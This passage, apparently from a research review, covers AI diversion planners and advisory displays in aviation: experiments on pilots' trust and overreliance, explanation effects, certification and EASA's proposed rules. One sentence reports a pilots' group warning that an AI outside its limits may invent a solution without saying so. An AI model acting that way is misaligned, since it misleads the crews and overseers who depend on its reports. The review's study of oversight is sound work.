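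The baseline display showed the helicopter, the waypoints and the weather. The advisory display added the shortest safe route with at most one turn, without giving reasons. The constraint display instead shaded every point where a single turn would keep the helicopter clear of the weather. It also drew ellipses around the direct path. Turning anywhere on the first ellipse added one kilometre to the journey, the second added two, and so on, so pilots could compare routes without receiving a recommendation.

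The researchers then created two situations that the calculation could not handle. In one, the best route led through a gap between two storms and needed two turns. In the other, a new storm appeared on the map but was missing from the calculation.

| Pilots who chose the best route, out of 8 | Baseline | Advice | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between two storms | 8 | 2 | 7 |
| New storm missing from the calculation | 6 | 4 | 7 |

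With advice, pilots made the best choice in 6 of 16 cases, compared with 14 of 16 with either of the other displays. The difference was statistically significant for the gap (p < 0.01) but not for the new storm, after correction for multiple tests. The route suggested for the new storm ran straight through it, and the pilots could see that this was wrong. Half of them still went round the storm on the suggested side, although the other way was shorter. A pilot reasoning backward might do the same, adjusting a recommendation instead of starting afresh.

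Advice helped in some respects. On the course with the gap, no pilot with advice overestimated how far the fuel would last over the whole course, while pilots made four such mistakes with the baseline display and five with the constraint display. After the new storm appeared, however, three of seven pilots with advice wrongly expected to reach the next waypoint, compared with none using the baseline display and one using the constraint display. This difference could be due to chance.

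The pilots preferred the advisory display overall, most clearly when the new storm had made its advice wrong. Friesen and colleagues suggest that the pilots valued the display's convenience and mostly did not notice that their decisions had become worse.

The experiment gives stronger evidence against unexplained advice than for displaying constraints, because pilots chose just as well with the plain map as with the constraint display. Several also found the constraint display hard to learn. It did not measurably worsen their choice of route, whereas the red highlights in the Hamburg scenario may have. This may be because an ellipse shows a distance and leaves the pilot to decide whether it matters, while a red cell already includes a judgement. But the two tasks differed in so many ways that this is only a guess.

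### Later trials of diversion assistants

*User-Centered Design of an Intelligent Pilot Advisory System for Non-Emergency Scenarios* (Ternus, 2024) describes an experiment at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, that separated the effect of explanations from that of the rest of the planner. Eighteen Airbus pilots used the planner in a cockpit simulator. It warned them of problems such as strong crosswinds or a closed runway and listed alternate airports. Nine of the pilots could also open pages that gave the source of a message, the planner's confidence in it, and the data behind an airport's rating.

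The explanations made little difference to trust. On a question about general trust in the planner, both groups averaged 3.67 out of 5 after the first session and 3.78 after the second. The only significant difference in trust was that, after the second session, pilots with the extra pages were more likely to feel that they had enough information to trust the planner adequately (3.78 against 2.67). With so many questions, one such difference could easily be due to chance. Several pilots also forgot that they could open the message details until someone reminded them, which weakened the test.

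Even so, seven of the nine pilots in each group wanted more detailed explanations and said in interviews that these would help them trust the planner, especially if the planner named the source of its data. Ternus did not measure whether the pilots accepted good advice and rejected bad advice. Six of her pilots asked for information on how full the surrounding airports were and where other aircraft were heading, which was the information missing in the Hamburg scenario.

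In two other DLR studies, pilots judged planners that rank airports by combining several criteria. In González Cabeza, Petersen and colleagues (2025), *DLR Project NICo*, seven two-pilot crews flew an A320 simulator with the flaps stuck. The planner gave equal weight to distance, fuel on arrival, stop margin and crosswind, but the pilots could change the weights. It used TOPSIS, a method that favours options close to an imaginary airport with the best value on every criterion and far from one with the worst. The pilots liked the planner and reported a very low workload, averaging 7.4 out of 100. The study had no comparison group, so these results do not support the researchers' claim that the planner lowered workload.

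In *Evaluation of an Alternate Airport Assistant Prototype*, Paul, González Cabeza and Schmitz showed an earlier prototype to 14 pilots online. Thirteen said that its filter for airline airports did not cover what an airline needs. The things they found missing included maintenance, medical care and a second independent runway in case one closed. Like the questions about fuel reserves in the 2024 experiment, these comments are more about what the planner's data cover than how it calculates a ranking.

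In *HARVIS*, Bejarano and colleagues (2022) had eight professional pilots test a rerouting assistant in an A320 simulator. The assistant had learned from past flights, and the pilots responded positively to the concept. According to Paul and colleagues, pilots in feedback sessions did ask for more insight into how it arrived at its suggestions. *LeRAAT* (2025) instead describes a large language model that uses aircraft manuals and live simulator data to advise the pilot, for instance on an alternate airport after a system failure. Its first evaluation with professional pilots explored whether the recommendations were relevant.

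The EU's HAIKU project (2022–2025) included a flight-deck assistant for planning and replanning routes, one of six uses listed in Linköping University's *HAIKU*. *Human-AI Teaming for Cockpit Assistance* (dos Reis, Villani and colleagues, 2024) describes the assistant, which is meant to help pilots avoid bad weather or choose an alternate airport. Pilot and assistant communicate through "operational intentions", high-level aims that both can work with. This could address the questions in the 2024 experiment about whether the planner's information suited what the pilot was trying to do. The paper describes the project at its midpoint, when early simulations were under way and a trial in a realistic simulator was still to come, and gives no results on trust or decisions.

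Another EU project, DARWIN, has moved a digital co-pilot from the simulator to flight tests. DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* reports its first crewed test flights, which included simulated emergencies. The co-pilot is meant to reduce pilots' workload, particularly with smaller crews.

Researchers in the EU's JARVIS project ask more directly how much pilots need to know about an assistant before they trust it. CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* describes simulator trials with 21 commercial pilots in September and October 2025. Each pilot flew three phases of flight with and without the assistant, while the researchers recorded eye movements, workload and decisions about the rest of the flight. They were still evaluating the data when CORDIS published its account. Comparing flights with and without the assistant can show whether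 it changes pilots' decisions, but the researchers would also have to vary the amount of explanation to learn how much pilots need.

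## What makes a planner deserve trust, and who judges it

In most of the experiments described so far, operators had to judge each recommendation themselves, sometimes with the help of an explanation. Aviation usually treats equipment differently. Pilots rely on an altimeter without assessing every reading because the manufacturer has tested it and a regulator has approved it. Similarly, the developer and regulator of a flight planner could establish beforehand that it is trustworthy, and operators could then rely on it within stated limits.

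What the display has to show depends on who judges the planner. Operators who judge each recommendation need an explanation they can check in the time they have. If the developer and the regulator have already judged the planner, operators mainly need to know its limits, and the evidence for its quality comes from tests they never see.

### Pilots who wanted a guarantee

The three pilots whom Storath and colleagues interviewed in 2022 wanted to know before they flew whether they could trust the planner. All three repeatedly said "So if I can trust the system", and they treated reliability as a condition for using a planner at all. The researchers concluded that pilots demand guaranteed trustworthiness and refuse to calibrate their trust in the middle of an emergency.

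The three pilots discussed two mock-ups. The first put warning icons next to individual values in a table of airports, for instance where the rescue helicopter was unreliable, and made no recommendations. The second asked the pilot to choose criteria and put them in order of importance. It then ranked the airports and, to explain the ranking, coloured each value according to how likely it was to meet the pilot's limit. Two of the pilots found the first mock-up more transparent because it had a box summarising the problems at a selected airport. The box did not explain the algorithm, but none of the pilots was interested in that. They wanted to know where the information came from, and one suggested linking each hint to its source in the briefing documents that pilots already use.

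The pilots largely took a trustworthy planner to mean one with complete, current and valid data. One pilot expected the planner to recalculate if a fault increased the aircraft's fuel consumption. Another was asked how he would cope with a no-fly zone missing from the planner's data. He replied that a system with so much influence must be one "on which we can really rely that such things are recognized and processed".

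The evidence that pilots refuse to calibrate their trust is thin. Storath and colleagues call their analysis loose. The clearest refusal came from a former fighter pilot who test-flies passenger aircraft, whereas the two airline pilots insisted that they always check. These positions are compatible if the pilots were objecting only to having to ask, for every recommendation, whether the algorithm had gone wrong. They were also discussing an imaginary emergency on a video call, and may behave differently in a real one.

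A guarantee could make pilots less careful, a risk they recognised themselves. One worried that the green cells in the ranking would encourage too much trust, while another said that a lot of green would give him a "good feeling" about his choice. The third wanted a design in which pilots "still need to think along". Official certification could also give pilots a defence in court, and Storath and colleagues note that pilots might therefore follow the planner when in doubt. They would be most tempted to do so when their reason for refusing is hard to document, such as a sense that the passengers could not stand another approach.

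### Facts that the planner does not have

The planners in these experiments lacked some facts that existed as data and that a developer could have supplied. For example, air traffic control knew that Hanover was filling up, and NASA's later planner included the medical facilities that its predecessor had lacked in the unequal-information scenarios. In these cases the pilots' demand is reasonable, because adding the data does more good than explaining a recommendation made without it.

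Only the people on board know some other facts. A planner does not record how ill the passengers feel after a rough approach, or how well the captain knows the airport. Storath and colleagues accept that software can hardly take such things into account, and ask only that it be flexible enough not to burden the pilot when they matter. Testing beforehand cannot establish that a recommendation is right when that depends on such facts. The developer can at most establish that the planner picks the best airport by certain criteria, given certain inputs.

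That would still leave the pilot much less to check. He would only have to ask whether anything outside the list matters today, without recalculating the crosswind or the fuel. But he would have to remember to ask, and a general warning about missing data did not ensure this in the Hamburg scenario.

Improving the planner makes this remaining job more important and easier to neglect. Suppose that in 5 of every 100 diversions the right choice depends on a fact the planner lacks, and that its recommendation is then always wrong. If it is also wrong in 10 per cent of the other 95, it makes about 14.5 bad recommendations, about a third of them because of missing facts. If better engineering cuts that 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the planner makes only about 6 bad recommendations, but 84 per cent of them are due to missing facts. The pilot then sees bad advice less than half as often, but only the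 pilot can catch most of it. In the University of Western Australia's experiments, participants accepted more bad advice from the planner they knew to be more reliable.

### Controllers watching two automated agents

Air traffic controllers may soon receive similar advice. Project Bluebird, a partnership between the air traffic provider NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, is developing software that proposes clearances (instructions to an aircraft to change its height or heading). In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), controllers thought aloud while watching two such programs, Hawk and Falcon, direct simulated traffic, but they did not have to accept or reject anything.

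For any aircraft the controllers selected, the display marked the "relevant" traffic, the other aircraft that limited where it could safely go. (Aircraft must stay at least five nautical miles or 1,000 feet apart.) Hawk, which follows rules and chooses only the next clearance, marked every aircraft that might come too close to the selected one. Falcon first searches for the most efficient path for an aircraft entering the sector. It then finds the traffic in the way and the traffic that affects those aircraft, and plans for all of them together. The display drew these plans as lines on the map.

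The markings helped the controllers diagnose mistakes. Hawk had marked a flight called TomJet because a faster aircraft was behind it. The controllers saw that the difference in speed was 12 knots, "which is basically nothing". At that rate, the gap shrinks by one nautical mile every five minutes. They concluded that Hawk was too cautious. In another case, even with the display, they could not work out why Hawk kept directing an aircraft that a competent controller would already have returned to its own navigation. Falcon's complete plans gave them more information, but one controller found them "a lot to interpret".

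Seeing how the programs worked let the controllers decide whether to trust them, and they often found that the programs fell short of good controlling. One controller described growing more negative each time a program failed to deal early with a pair of aircraft. Even a transparent and safe program could fail to earn their trust. If trust should follow trustworthiness, this is a good result, because the display exposed faults and trust fell.

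Procter and colleagues present these entirely qualitative findings as preliminary. The paper does not report how many controllers took part, compare trust ratings, or compare sessions with and without the markings. Experienced controllers might have spotted some of the faults from the clearances alone. Because nobody had to act on a proposal, the study also provides no evidence about reliance.

The standard the controllers used to judge the programs is also uncertain. A program that turns an aircraft later than they would may be controlling badly, or only differently. Göritzlehner and colleagues (2014) and the European research project MAHALO ran experiments on advice for resolving conflicts between aircraft, and separated explaining the advice from matching it to the controller's own style. Matching could raise agreement without helping anyone understand the software or catch its errors.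 It could also preserve bad habits. A planner that had learned the style of some crews in NASA's 2010 simulator trial would have recommended the long runway at Colorado Springs despite the snow and the crosswind.

### What testing can establish

A certifier's task differs from a pilot's. *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lyons, Clark and colleagues, 2017) describes certification as arguing, with evidence, that the system will always behave as intended. Testers cannot try every combination of failures, so they first test each software component in isolation and test how the components interact later. Safety rules also imply that critical software must always produce the same output from the same input. A conventional route-finding algorithm can meet that requirement, but software that keeps adapting during use cannot.

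What could a series of successful tests show about a diversion planner? Suppose experts examine its recommendations in 300 simulated diversions and find none that is bad. If the true share of bad recommendations is *p*, the probability of this result is

(1 − *p*)^300

which falls below 5 per cent once *p* exceeds about 1 per cent. The testers can therefore be fairly confident that the planner gives bad advice in fewer than one in 100 diversions. To bring the figure down to one in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 diversions without an error. They would also need experts who could establish the right airport in each case, which NASA's experiments with airline pilots did not have.

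The conclusion holds only for diversions like the ones in the test, so developers have to declare an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the software is meant to work. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, wants evidence that there are no safety gaps in that range. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), the agency suggests dividing the range into small cells and checking whether each contains enough data and whether the software behaves stably there.

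The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of quantities the planner uses. Six quantities, such as crosswind and runway length, divided into five bands each, give 5^6, or 15,625, combinations. The mock-ups in the 2022 interviews used about twenty criteria, which would give 5^20, or about 95 trillion. Developers cannot test that many, so they have to argue that most of the combinations cannot occur or that the planner treats whole groups of them alike.

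Even perfect coverage would not solve the no-fly zone problem. If closed airspace is not an input to the planner, it is not among the dimensions the developer divides into cells. Monitoring during the flight has the same gap, because software can raise an alarm only about quantities it receives.

Lyons and colleagues point out that certification in civil aviation relies heavily on a human pilot to deal with whatever arises in untested conditions. This works badly if the pilot relies on the certificate and assumes that the tests covered the cases he is expected to catch.

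Lyons and colleagues propose to connect the two kinds of judgement. Designers, testers and users would all see the system's goals, reasoning and limits, and would then work with it in a wide range of training scenarios. They cite the US National Research Council's conclusion that certification is necessary, but not sufficient, for people to trust advanced adaptive systems. For a diversion planner, the training could include simulator sessions with deliberately bad recommendations, some caused by a missing fact. Pilots would learn what the planner's mistakes look like, and the airline would find out how often they notice them. This is still a proposal, and it is unclear whether such training would carry over to a real emergency.

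### What EASA asks of developers

EASA set out its expectations in a March 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*. Its examples of Level 1B systems ("human assistance") include an assistant that provides "the optimised diversion option or optimised route selection". EASA considers an explanation necessary at this level because a person still has to make the decision. The guidance is not binding and covers only machine learning. It would therefore exclude NASA's planners, which used formulas and a standard search method, and the hand-tuned scoring function in the 2024 experiment, although pilots face much the same difficulties with them.

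The examples in the right-hand column are illustrations, not EASA's.

| What the 2024 paper asks for | What it could mean for a diversion planner |
|---|---|
| Explanations that let the user assess whether the output is appropriate | The display lists the facts behind the ranking and their sources |
| Detail suited to the task, the situation and the user's expertise | One line during a cabin fire, a full comparison when the destination closes an hour ahead |
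| More detail on request | The pilot can open the weather report behind a rating |
| Valid explanations | If the display blames the crosswind, the crosswind really did lower the ranking |
| Information about unsafe operating conditions, and training in what to do | A warning that the wind is stronger than in any test, with a procedure to follow |

EASA's list of what an explanation might contain includes the contextual facts that the software selected and analysed, the weight it gave each factor, and any trade-off it made between safety and cost. The list of facts comes closest to what pilots asked for in the German interviews. Pilots could also use it to notice what is missing, but only if they think to look.

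The paper is less clear about whether an explanation should help operators judge the advice or persuade them to accept it. Its central objective is about judgement, but EASA also suggests that operators who trust the system may accept less detail, and that those with little trust may want more to "reinforce or build trust" and accept the decision. A developer who followed this suggestion would give the least detail to the operators least inclined to question the planner. Elsewhere EASA says that explanation is only one of many influences on trust, along with experience, predictability and the system's proven reliability. It also notes, rightly, that trust will not rise when an explanation warns of a malfunction.

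EASA's position on emergencies is close to that of the pilots in the 2022 interviews. The agency asks for concise explanations when time is short, and gives time-critical situations as an example of when the explanation can wait until afterwards. Until then, the operator would have to rely on their training. EASA calls this "latent explainability", meaning that someone who knows how the system works can supply the reasons themselves.

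EASA's objectives for more advanced software would help when only the pilot knows a relevant fact. At Level 2B, where a person and the software work out a solution together, the software should be able to act on the operator's arguments and change its representation of the situation when the operator asks. A pilot could then tell the planner about the no-fly zone and receive a new ranking. EASA's example at this level is a virtual co-pilot for single-pilot flights. EASA does not set these objectives for a Level 1B diversion planner, which arguably needs them just as much.

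At the same advanced level, the software should also detect poor decisions by the operator when time is short, and alert him. A captain who gives up a second approach because his passengers are too ill might receive a warning from a system that has no information about them. EASA recognises part of this difficulty when it says that a decision can be judged only by the information available to the person who made it.

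### The proposed rules and their status in 2026

EASA published its first proposal for AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 in response to the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act. It sets out general specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. According to the agency's statements in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, developers and operators would have to assure the software from design through service. They would define measurable indicators of performance, look for deviations and keep records that investigators can trace. The software could not keep learning in operation. Developers would train it offline and introduce each new version through a documented change. At first, the agency would also limit how critical a function AI may perform.

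The ban on learning in service makes certification more meaningful, because the planner in the cockpit stays the one the regulator assessed. But the planner would also keep making a newly discovered mistake until the developer had changed and reassessed the planner, so pilots would need to know about the mistake in the meantime.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that regulators should certify AI to the same standards as any other aircraft system, that "black box" software is unsuitable, and that people must keep sole authority over decisions. It also warned that an AI system operating outside its limits may invent a solution without indicating that it has done so. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* reports that the group that helped to draft the proposed standard included the FAA and companies such as Boeing, Thales and Amazon,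 so some of the firms that may have to meet the standard helped to write it.

None of this was final by September 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that comments on the proposal had closed in March and that EASA had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal is meant to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) released a draft of its next concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds symbolic AI, so it might cover some planners that do not use machine learning. It also adds reinforcement learning and extends the guidance to operations with a remote human operator or none present.

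In a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It suggests that regulators ask whether the role a developer assigns to people is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. It also proposes that an AI tool used inside an approved organisation may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs, but does need it if people rely on those outputs in safety-related work without such verification.

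By that standard, a planner would need assurance even though the pilot makes the final decision. The pilots in NASA's 2016 experiment often did not verify the planner's advice, and part of the planner's purpose is to save them that work.

### Judging a planner in service

Once airlines use a planner, its record can provide evidence that testing did not. EASA wants regulators to ask how an organisation would detect declining performance, misuse or unexpected behaviour after deployment. An airline that reviewed only the recommendations its pilots rejected would find mainly the errors they were already catching. For the pilot without explanations in the first invented example, this review would find 8 of the 20 bad recommendations and miss the 12 he accepted. The airline would also have to examine a sample of accepted recommendations, including some from flights that ended safely.

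Acceptance rates are easier to collect but much harder to interpret. Aerospace America reported that Alaska Airlines' dispatchers accepted 32 per cent of the program's suggestions, but that figure comes from the airline's own trial and is not an independent assessment of their decisions. The dispatchers may have been right to reject most of the suggestions, perhaps because they knew of restrictions that the program did not take into account, or they may have turned down many good routes. A later rise to 60 per cent could mean that the program had improved, that the dispatchers understood it, or that they had stopped checking. To tell these explanations apart, an independent reviewer would have to judge a sample of suggestions without knowing which ones the dispatchers had accepted.

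Developers' claims about explanation need the same caution. FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit aid named after the decision procedure many pilots learn, was a finalist in a competition that EASA held in September 2026. Its maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, says that it compares options, identifies uncertainty and lets the crew trace its reasoning. AVweb reports that the conference audience was to choose the winners by vote, but such a vote doesn't test whether pilots make better decisions with the aid.

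Experienced users could share the job of judging a planner with the pilot who relies on it in an emergency and the regulator who assesses it years earlier. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes how this could work in air traffic control. Experienced controllers, such as supervisors, keep testing the software. They collect the errors that controllers in different sectors have noticed, look for common themes and decide in which situations to use it. Engineers then trace the causes and turn the reports into technical requirements.

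An airline could give this task to a few senior pilots and dispatchers. They would see the diversions of a whole fleet, whereas a single pilot makes very few. After one case like Hamburg's, they could instruct crews to ask about capacity whenever a large airport closes, without waiting for the developer to add traffic data. They would also have time to study the explanations that pilots have to skim or ignore, though only the crew would know how the passengers were feeling. Routine use would help crews judge the planner too. One of the German airline pilots said that he would need to use a planner "in everyday situations" before he would use it in abnormal ones. A crew that had watched it rank airports on a hundred quiet flights would know something about how it tends to rank them.

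## Why an explanation can raise trust without improving decisions

In both of NASA's main experiments, airline pilots reported the most trust when the planner gave its reasons, but neither experiment showed that they chose better airports. An explanation may expose an error that a pilot can check, or persuade him by making the planner seem competent. It may take more time than it saves. It may also describe the planner's calculation accurately without mentioning a factor that the calculation left out. Each of these effects is compatible with higher trust, but they would lead pilots to respond differently to bad advice.

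### One diversion, four possible effects

Suppose a violent passenger forces a crew to divert at night. The planner recommends a small airport 12 minutes away instead of a larger one 20 minutes away. The display gives the reasons: the runway is 5,500 feet long, there is a 20-knot headwind, and the aircraft needs only 4,800 feet. The planner calculates that distance using the Emergency Landing Planner's rule of 40 feet of runway per knot of ground speed. The aircraft lands at an airspeed of 140 knots, so its ground speed is 120 knots and it needs 120 × 40 = 4,800 feet.

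The planner's weather report may be an hour old. If the wind now blows straight across the runway, the aircraft has no headwind from either end and needs 5,600 feet, 100 more than the runway has. If the explanation shows the wind figure the planner used, a pilot who has just heard the current wind on the radio can compare the two and either spot the outdated figure or confirm the advice. When an explanation exposes errors in this way, pilots should accept more good advice and less bad advice.

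A recommendation can be right even when its explanation is wrong. If the wind has only dropped to 10 knots, the planner's figure is wrong, but the aircraft needs 5,200 feet, so the airport is still suitable. Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) call such advice "right for the wrong reason" and warn that people may reject it because they found a flaw in the explanation.

An explanation can persuade the pilot even if he doesn't check it. He reads three precise figures, concludes that the planner has been thorough, and accepts its advice without comparing its wind figure with what he heard on the radio. He would accept the advice even if that figure were wrong.

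The time it takes to check the advice matters because the crew is busy. The pilot has to find the current wind and redo the runway calculation, perhaps for both airports. If that takes as long as choosing an airport himself, he may ignore the explanation and decide as he would have without it. Or he may check everything and reach the same decision several minutes later.

Finally, the explanation may state the wind correctly but omit that the small airport has no police at night, because the planner has no data on police. Since everything in the explanation is true, checking it carefully may make the pilot more confident in a bad recommendation. Encouraging pilots to read explanations more closely could therefore reduce persuasion but would not help with omissions.

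| Effect of the explanation | Good advice | Bad advice: old wind report | Bad advice: no police |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Exposes an error** | Accepted more | Accepted less | No change |
| **Persuades** | Accepted more | Accepted more | Accepted more |
| **Costs too much to check** | No change | No change | No change |
| **Leaves out a relevant fact** | Accepted more | Does not apply | Accepted more |

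Neither trust ratings nor overall agreement can distinguish these effects. An experiment would need to include all three kinds of recommendation and record how long the pilots took.

The same explanations can also reduce one kind of mistake and increase another. Suppose pilots accept 60 per cent of bad advice without explanations. With them, they accept 30 per cent when the error is visible in the explanation and 75 per cent when a fact is missing. If *v* is the share of bad recommendations with a visible error, the change in acceptance, in percentage points, is

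−30*v* + 15(1 − *v*) = 15 − 45*v*.

Explanations reduce acceptance of bad advice only if more than a third of the errors are visible. In the earlier example of a planner that engineers improved, missing facts caused about a third of the bad recommendations before the improvements and 84 per cent after them. If all the other errors were visible, explanations would lower acceptance of bad advice by about 14 percentage points with the original planner but raise it by about 8 with the improved one.

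### Evidence that explanations persuade

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested explanations on tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good. In most earlier studies the AI had been much better, so an explanation could improve results just by persuading people to follow it. The researchers recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer questions from a law-school admission test. Participants with AI help saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation, which was either a highlighting of the words in the review that had most influenced the answer or, for test questions, a short written argument.

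On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89 per cent of the time. Adding highlights did not reliably change this (88 per cent), and explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy on the other tasks either. On the beer reviews and the test questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as would be expected if explanations persuade people to accept the answer either way. The two effects largely cancelled out.

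The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong, people were about 5 per cent more accurate if they saw highlights than if they saw only the AI's confidence. Most of the AI's mistakes there were on reviews that people found easy, so people may have noticed the mistakes and become warier. People may reject an obviously wrong answer even when it comes with a persuasive explanation.

For the test questions, one of the researchers wrote an argument for every answer, including the wrong ones, in the style of a test-preparation book. These explanations were therefore written to persuade, and may have misled people more than a planner's list of wind and runway figures would. But they resemble the fluent arguments that language models can now write for wrong answers.

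People's opinions of the AI did not match their results. For the beer reviews, the best-liked version highlighted phrases that one of the researchers had chosen. Of the people who saw it, 70 per cent called the AI's help useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only the AI's confidence. For the book reviews, the figures were 65 and 49 per cent. Rating the AI's help as useful is not the same as trusting it, but a designer who asked only for opinions would have concluded that these explanations were an improvement.

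Bansal and colleagues also tried to make people more sceptical when the AI was unsure. When the AI's confidence fell below a threshold, the display highlighted evidence for the other answer as well. People then followed the uncertain answers less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. For each set of reviews, 18 of the 25 low-confidence answers were right, so people had to work out which ones to reject, not just doubt them all.

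A person who always recognises bad advice can still make a bad decision. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that is right 10 per cent of the time, and two people who can always tell when it is right. Alone, one person is right 80 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent. If they follow the AI when it is right and decide for themselves when it is wrong, the first is right in 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82 per cent of cases and the second in 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55 per cent. A pilot who correctly rejects the small airport still has to find one with police and a long enough runway.

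Behzad and colleagues found that showing people the model's confidence in its income predictions changed which suggestions they followed, but their reported trust in the suggestions did not differ significantly between the displays. The reverse can also happen, with trust rising but decisions not improving.

### When checking is cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people accept bad advice partly because checking it is not worth the effort. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as long as doing the task. Vasconcelos and colleagues therefore used mazes, which are hard to solve but easy to check. People had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. Its explanation was a path drawn to the exit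 it had chosen, and the path went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

With small and medium mazes, the drawn path made no reliable difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. With the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, it reduced overreliance and made people more accurate. Listing the same path in words ("left, up, right") did not help, presumably because people had to trace the directions through the maze themselves. The written directions did not increase overreliance either, so a hard-to-use explanation does not always persuade people.

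People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. But the Western Australian students who chose between vehicles did not reject more bad advice when a mistake cost them more. Higher stakes may therefore help only when people have a practical way to find the error.

In an exploratory test, the researchers coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw it accepted none of the wrong answers. But software that can detect its own error has no reason to recommend the wrong answer. A planner that had the new wind data would recalculate the runway length. Without that data, it could still mark the weather report as an hour old, so the pilot would know where to look.

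These experiments are good evidence that explanations can expose errors, and that the effort of checking affects whether people find them. They provide no evidence about omissions, because every wrong answer came with a visible flaw and nobody had to recall a fact that was missing from the maze.

Drawing on results like these, Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the advice, and that an accurate account of the AI's reasoning often doesn't. For example, a highlighted sentence about special effects may accurately show why an AI called a film review positive, even though the reviewer went on to call the film terrible. They list 29 experimental tasks. In the five where they judged that explanations allowed verification, people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In 21 of the others, people with the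 AI did not, and in the remaining three they did just as well without explanations.

The pattern isn't an independent test of the theory, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were available. In several of the unsuccessful experiments, the AI was also much more accurate than the people, which left them less room to improve on it.

Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits and a person who must find the closest one. If the AI draws a path to one exit, the person can check that the path is valid but not that it is the shortest. Fok and Weld expect this explanation to fail and paths to all three exits to work, but they tested neither prediction. A planner that recommends a diversion by explaining why one runway is safe has the same problem, because the pilot needs to know whether another would be better. The pilot in NASA's trial who wanted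 to know why the planner had passed over the closest airport was asking for this comparison.

Even a comparison helps only if it shows the information the decision depends on. Paths drawn to three exits show which exit is closest only if each path is the shortest route to its exit. A table comparing the two airports in the example would show the pilot that the small one is eight minutes closer, but it would help him with the violent passenger only if it also had a row for police availability.

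### What the reviews of transparency cover

Reviews of operator displays report more favourable results than the experiments on AI explanations. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) reviewed 17 experiments, published between 2000 and early 2021, that compared more and less transparent automation. Just over half were military. Performance tended to improve with greater transparency, though not in every study. Only two studies reported a higher workload, and the nine that measured situation awareness had mixed results.

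The review provides much less evidence about calibrated reliance. People responded to proposals in only six of the 17 studies; in the others they supervised or simply watched the automation. One of the six was Sadler and colleagues' experiment with airline pilots, which had no recommendations known to be bad, so at most five could show whether people rejected bad advice. The review does not list how often the advice was wrong. It also covers performance but not trust, so it cannot show how often the two diverged.

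In 12 of the studies the participants were not experts in the task, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. The researchers compared the direction of the results but did not pool them into an average effect, so a small study could influence the overall impression as much as a large one. In one helicopter study, participants' situation awareness was better on a test but not in their own ratings. The researchers suggest that the ratings may reflect how confident people feel about their awareness, which is another reason to measure decisions directly.

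In the pooled results of six experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues, students improved by accepting more good advice, not by rejecting more bad advice. Persuasion should have raised acceptance of both. The students may have found it easier to confirm good advice while still missing the errors in bad advice, which would fit a mixture of exposure and checking effort.

### Nuclear control rooms

Experienced operators do not always benefit from more transparency either. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. In the first two, the displays showed what the automatic controls on individual pieces of equipment were doing, partly by placing the information next to that equipment. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, the crews responded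 faster to faults, noticed more deviations and found the work less complex.

In the third experiment, software carried out whole procedures, such as starting up the plant from cold. Separate displays showed which step it was on, what it had done and what it would do next. The crews did no better at reaching their goals or responding to faults, and their workload and situation awareness did not improve. They also noticed fewer deviations in the plant and checked less information.

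The separate displays may have taken attention away from the plant, or the crews may have found the software's account of its work reassuring and so checked the plant less. The operators in NASA's ground-station trial also spent more time on the planner's display and, it seems, less on other sources. The nuclear experiments cannot show which happened, because the third differed from the others in both the kind of automation and the placement of the information.

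They also concern automation that acts, whereas a diversion planner only recommends. But like the software in the third experiment, the planner carries out a long chain of steps that the operator used to do, and shows him an account of them. Skraaning and Jamieson advise designers not to assume that what worked for individual controls will work for this kind of software.

### The case for explanations

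Many of the experiments in which explanations didn't improve decisions used explanations that people could hardly check. When an AI classifies a beer review, for example, a highlighted word shows what influenced the AI, but it doesn't settle whether the reviewer liked the beer. A flight planner works largely from facts that have an independent source, such as the wind, the runway length and the fuel, so a pilot can check its explanation against the radio or the charts, much as a person can follow a path drawn through a maze.

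An experiment by Mercado and colleagues also gives direct evidence that explanations can help people reject bad advice, not just persuade them to accept advice. Students rejected more bad plans when the display included the planner's reasons, predicted outcomes and uncertainty. Van de Merwe and colleagues count a similar experiment as a replication because its participants also chose the correct plan more often. Unlike a list of influential words, these displays gave students a way to judge the consequences of accepting a plan. The students had been given the facts that contradicted the bad advice, so the result may not fully apply in a cockpit.

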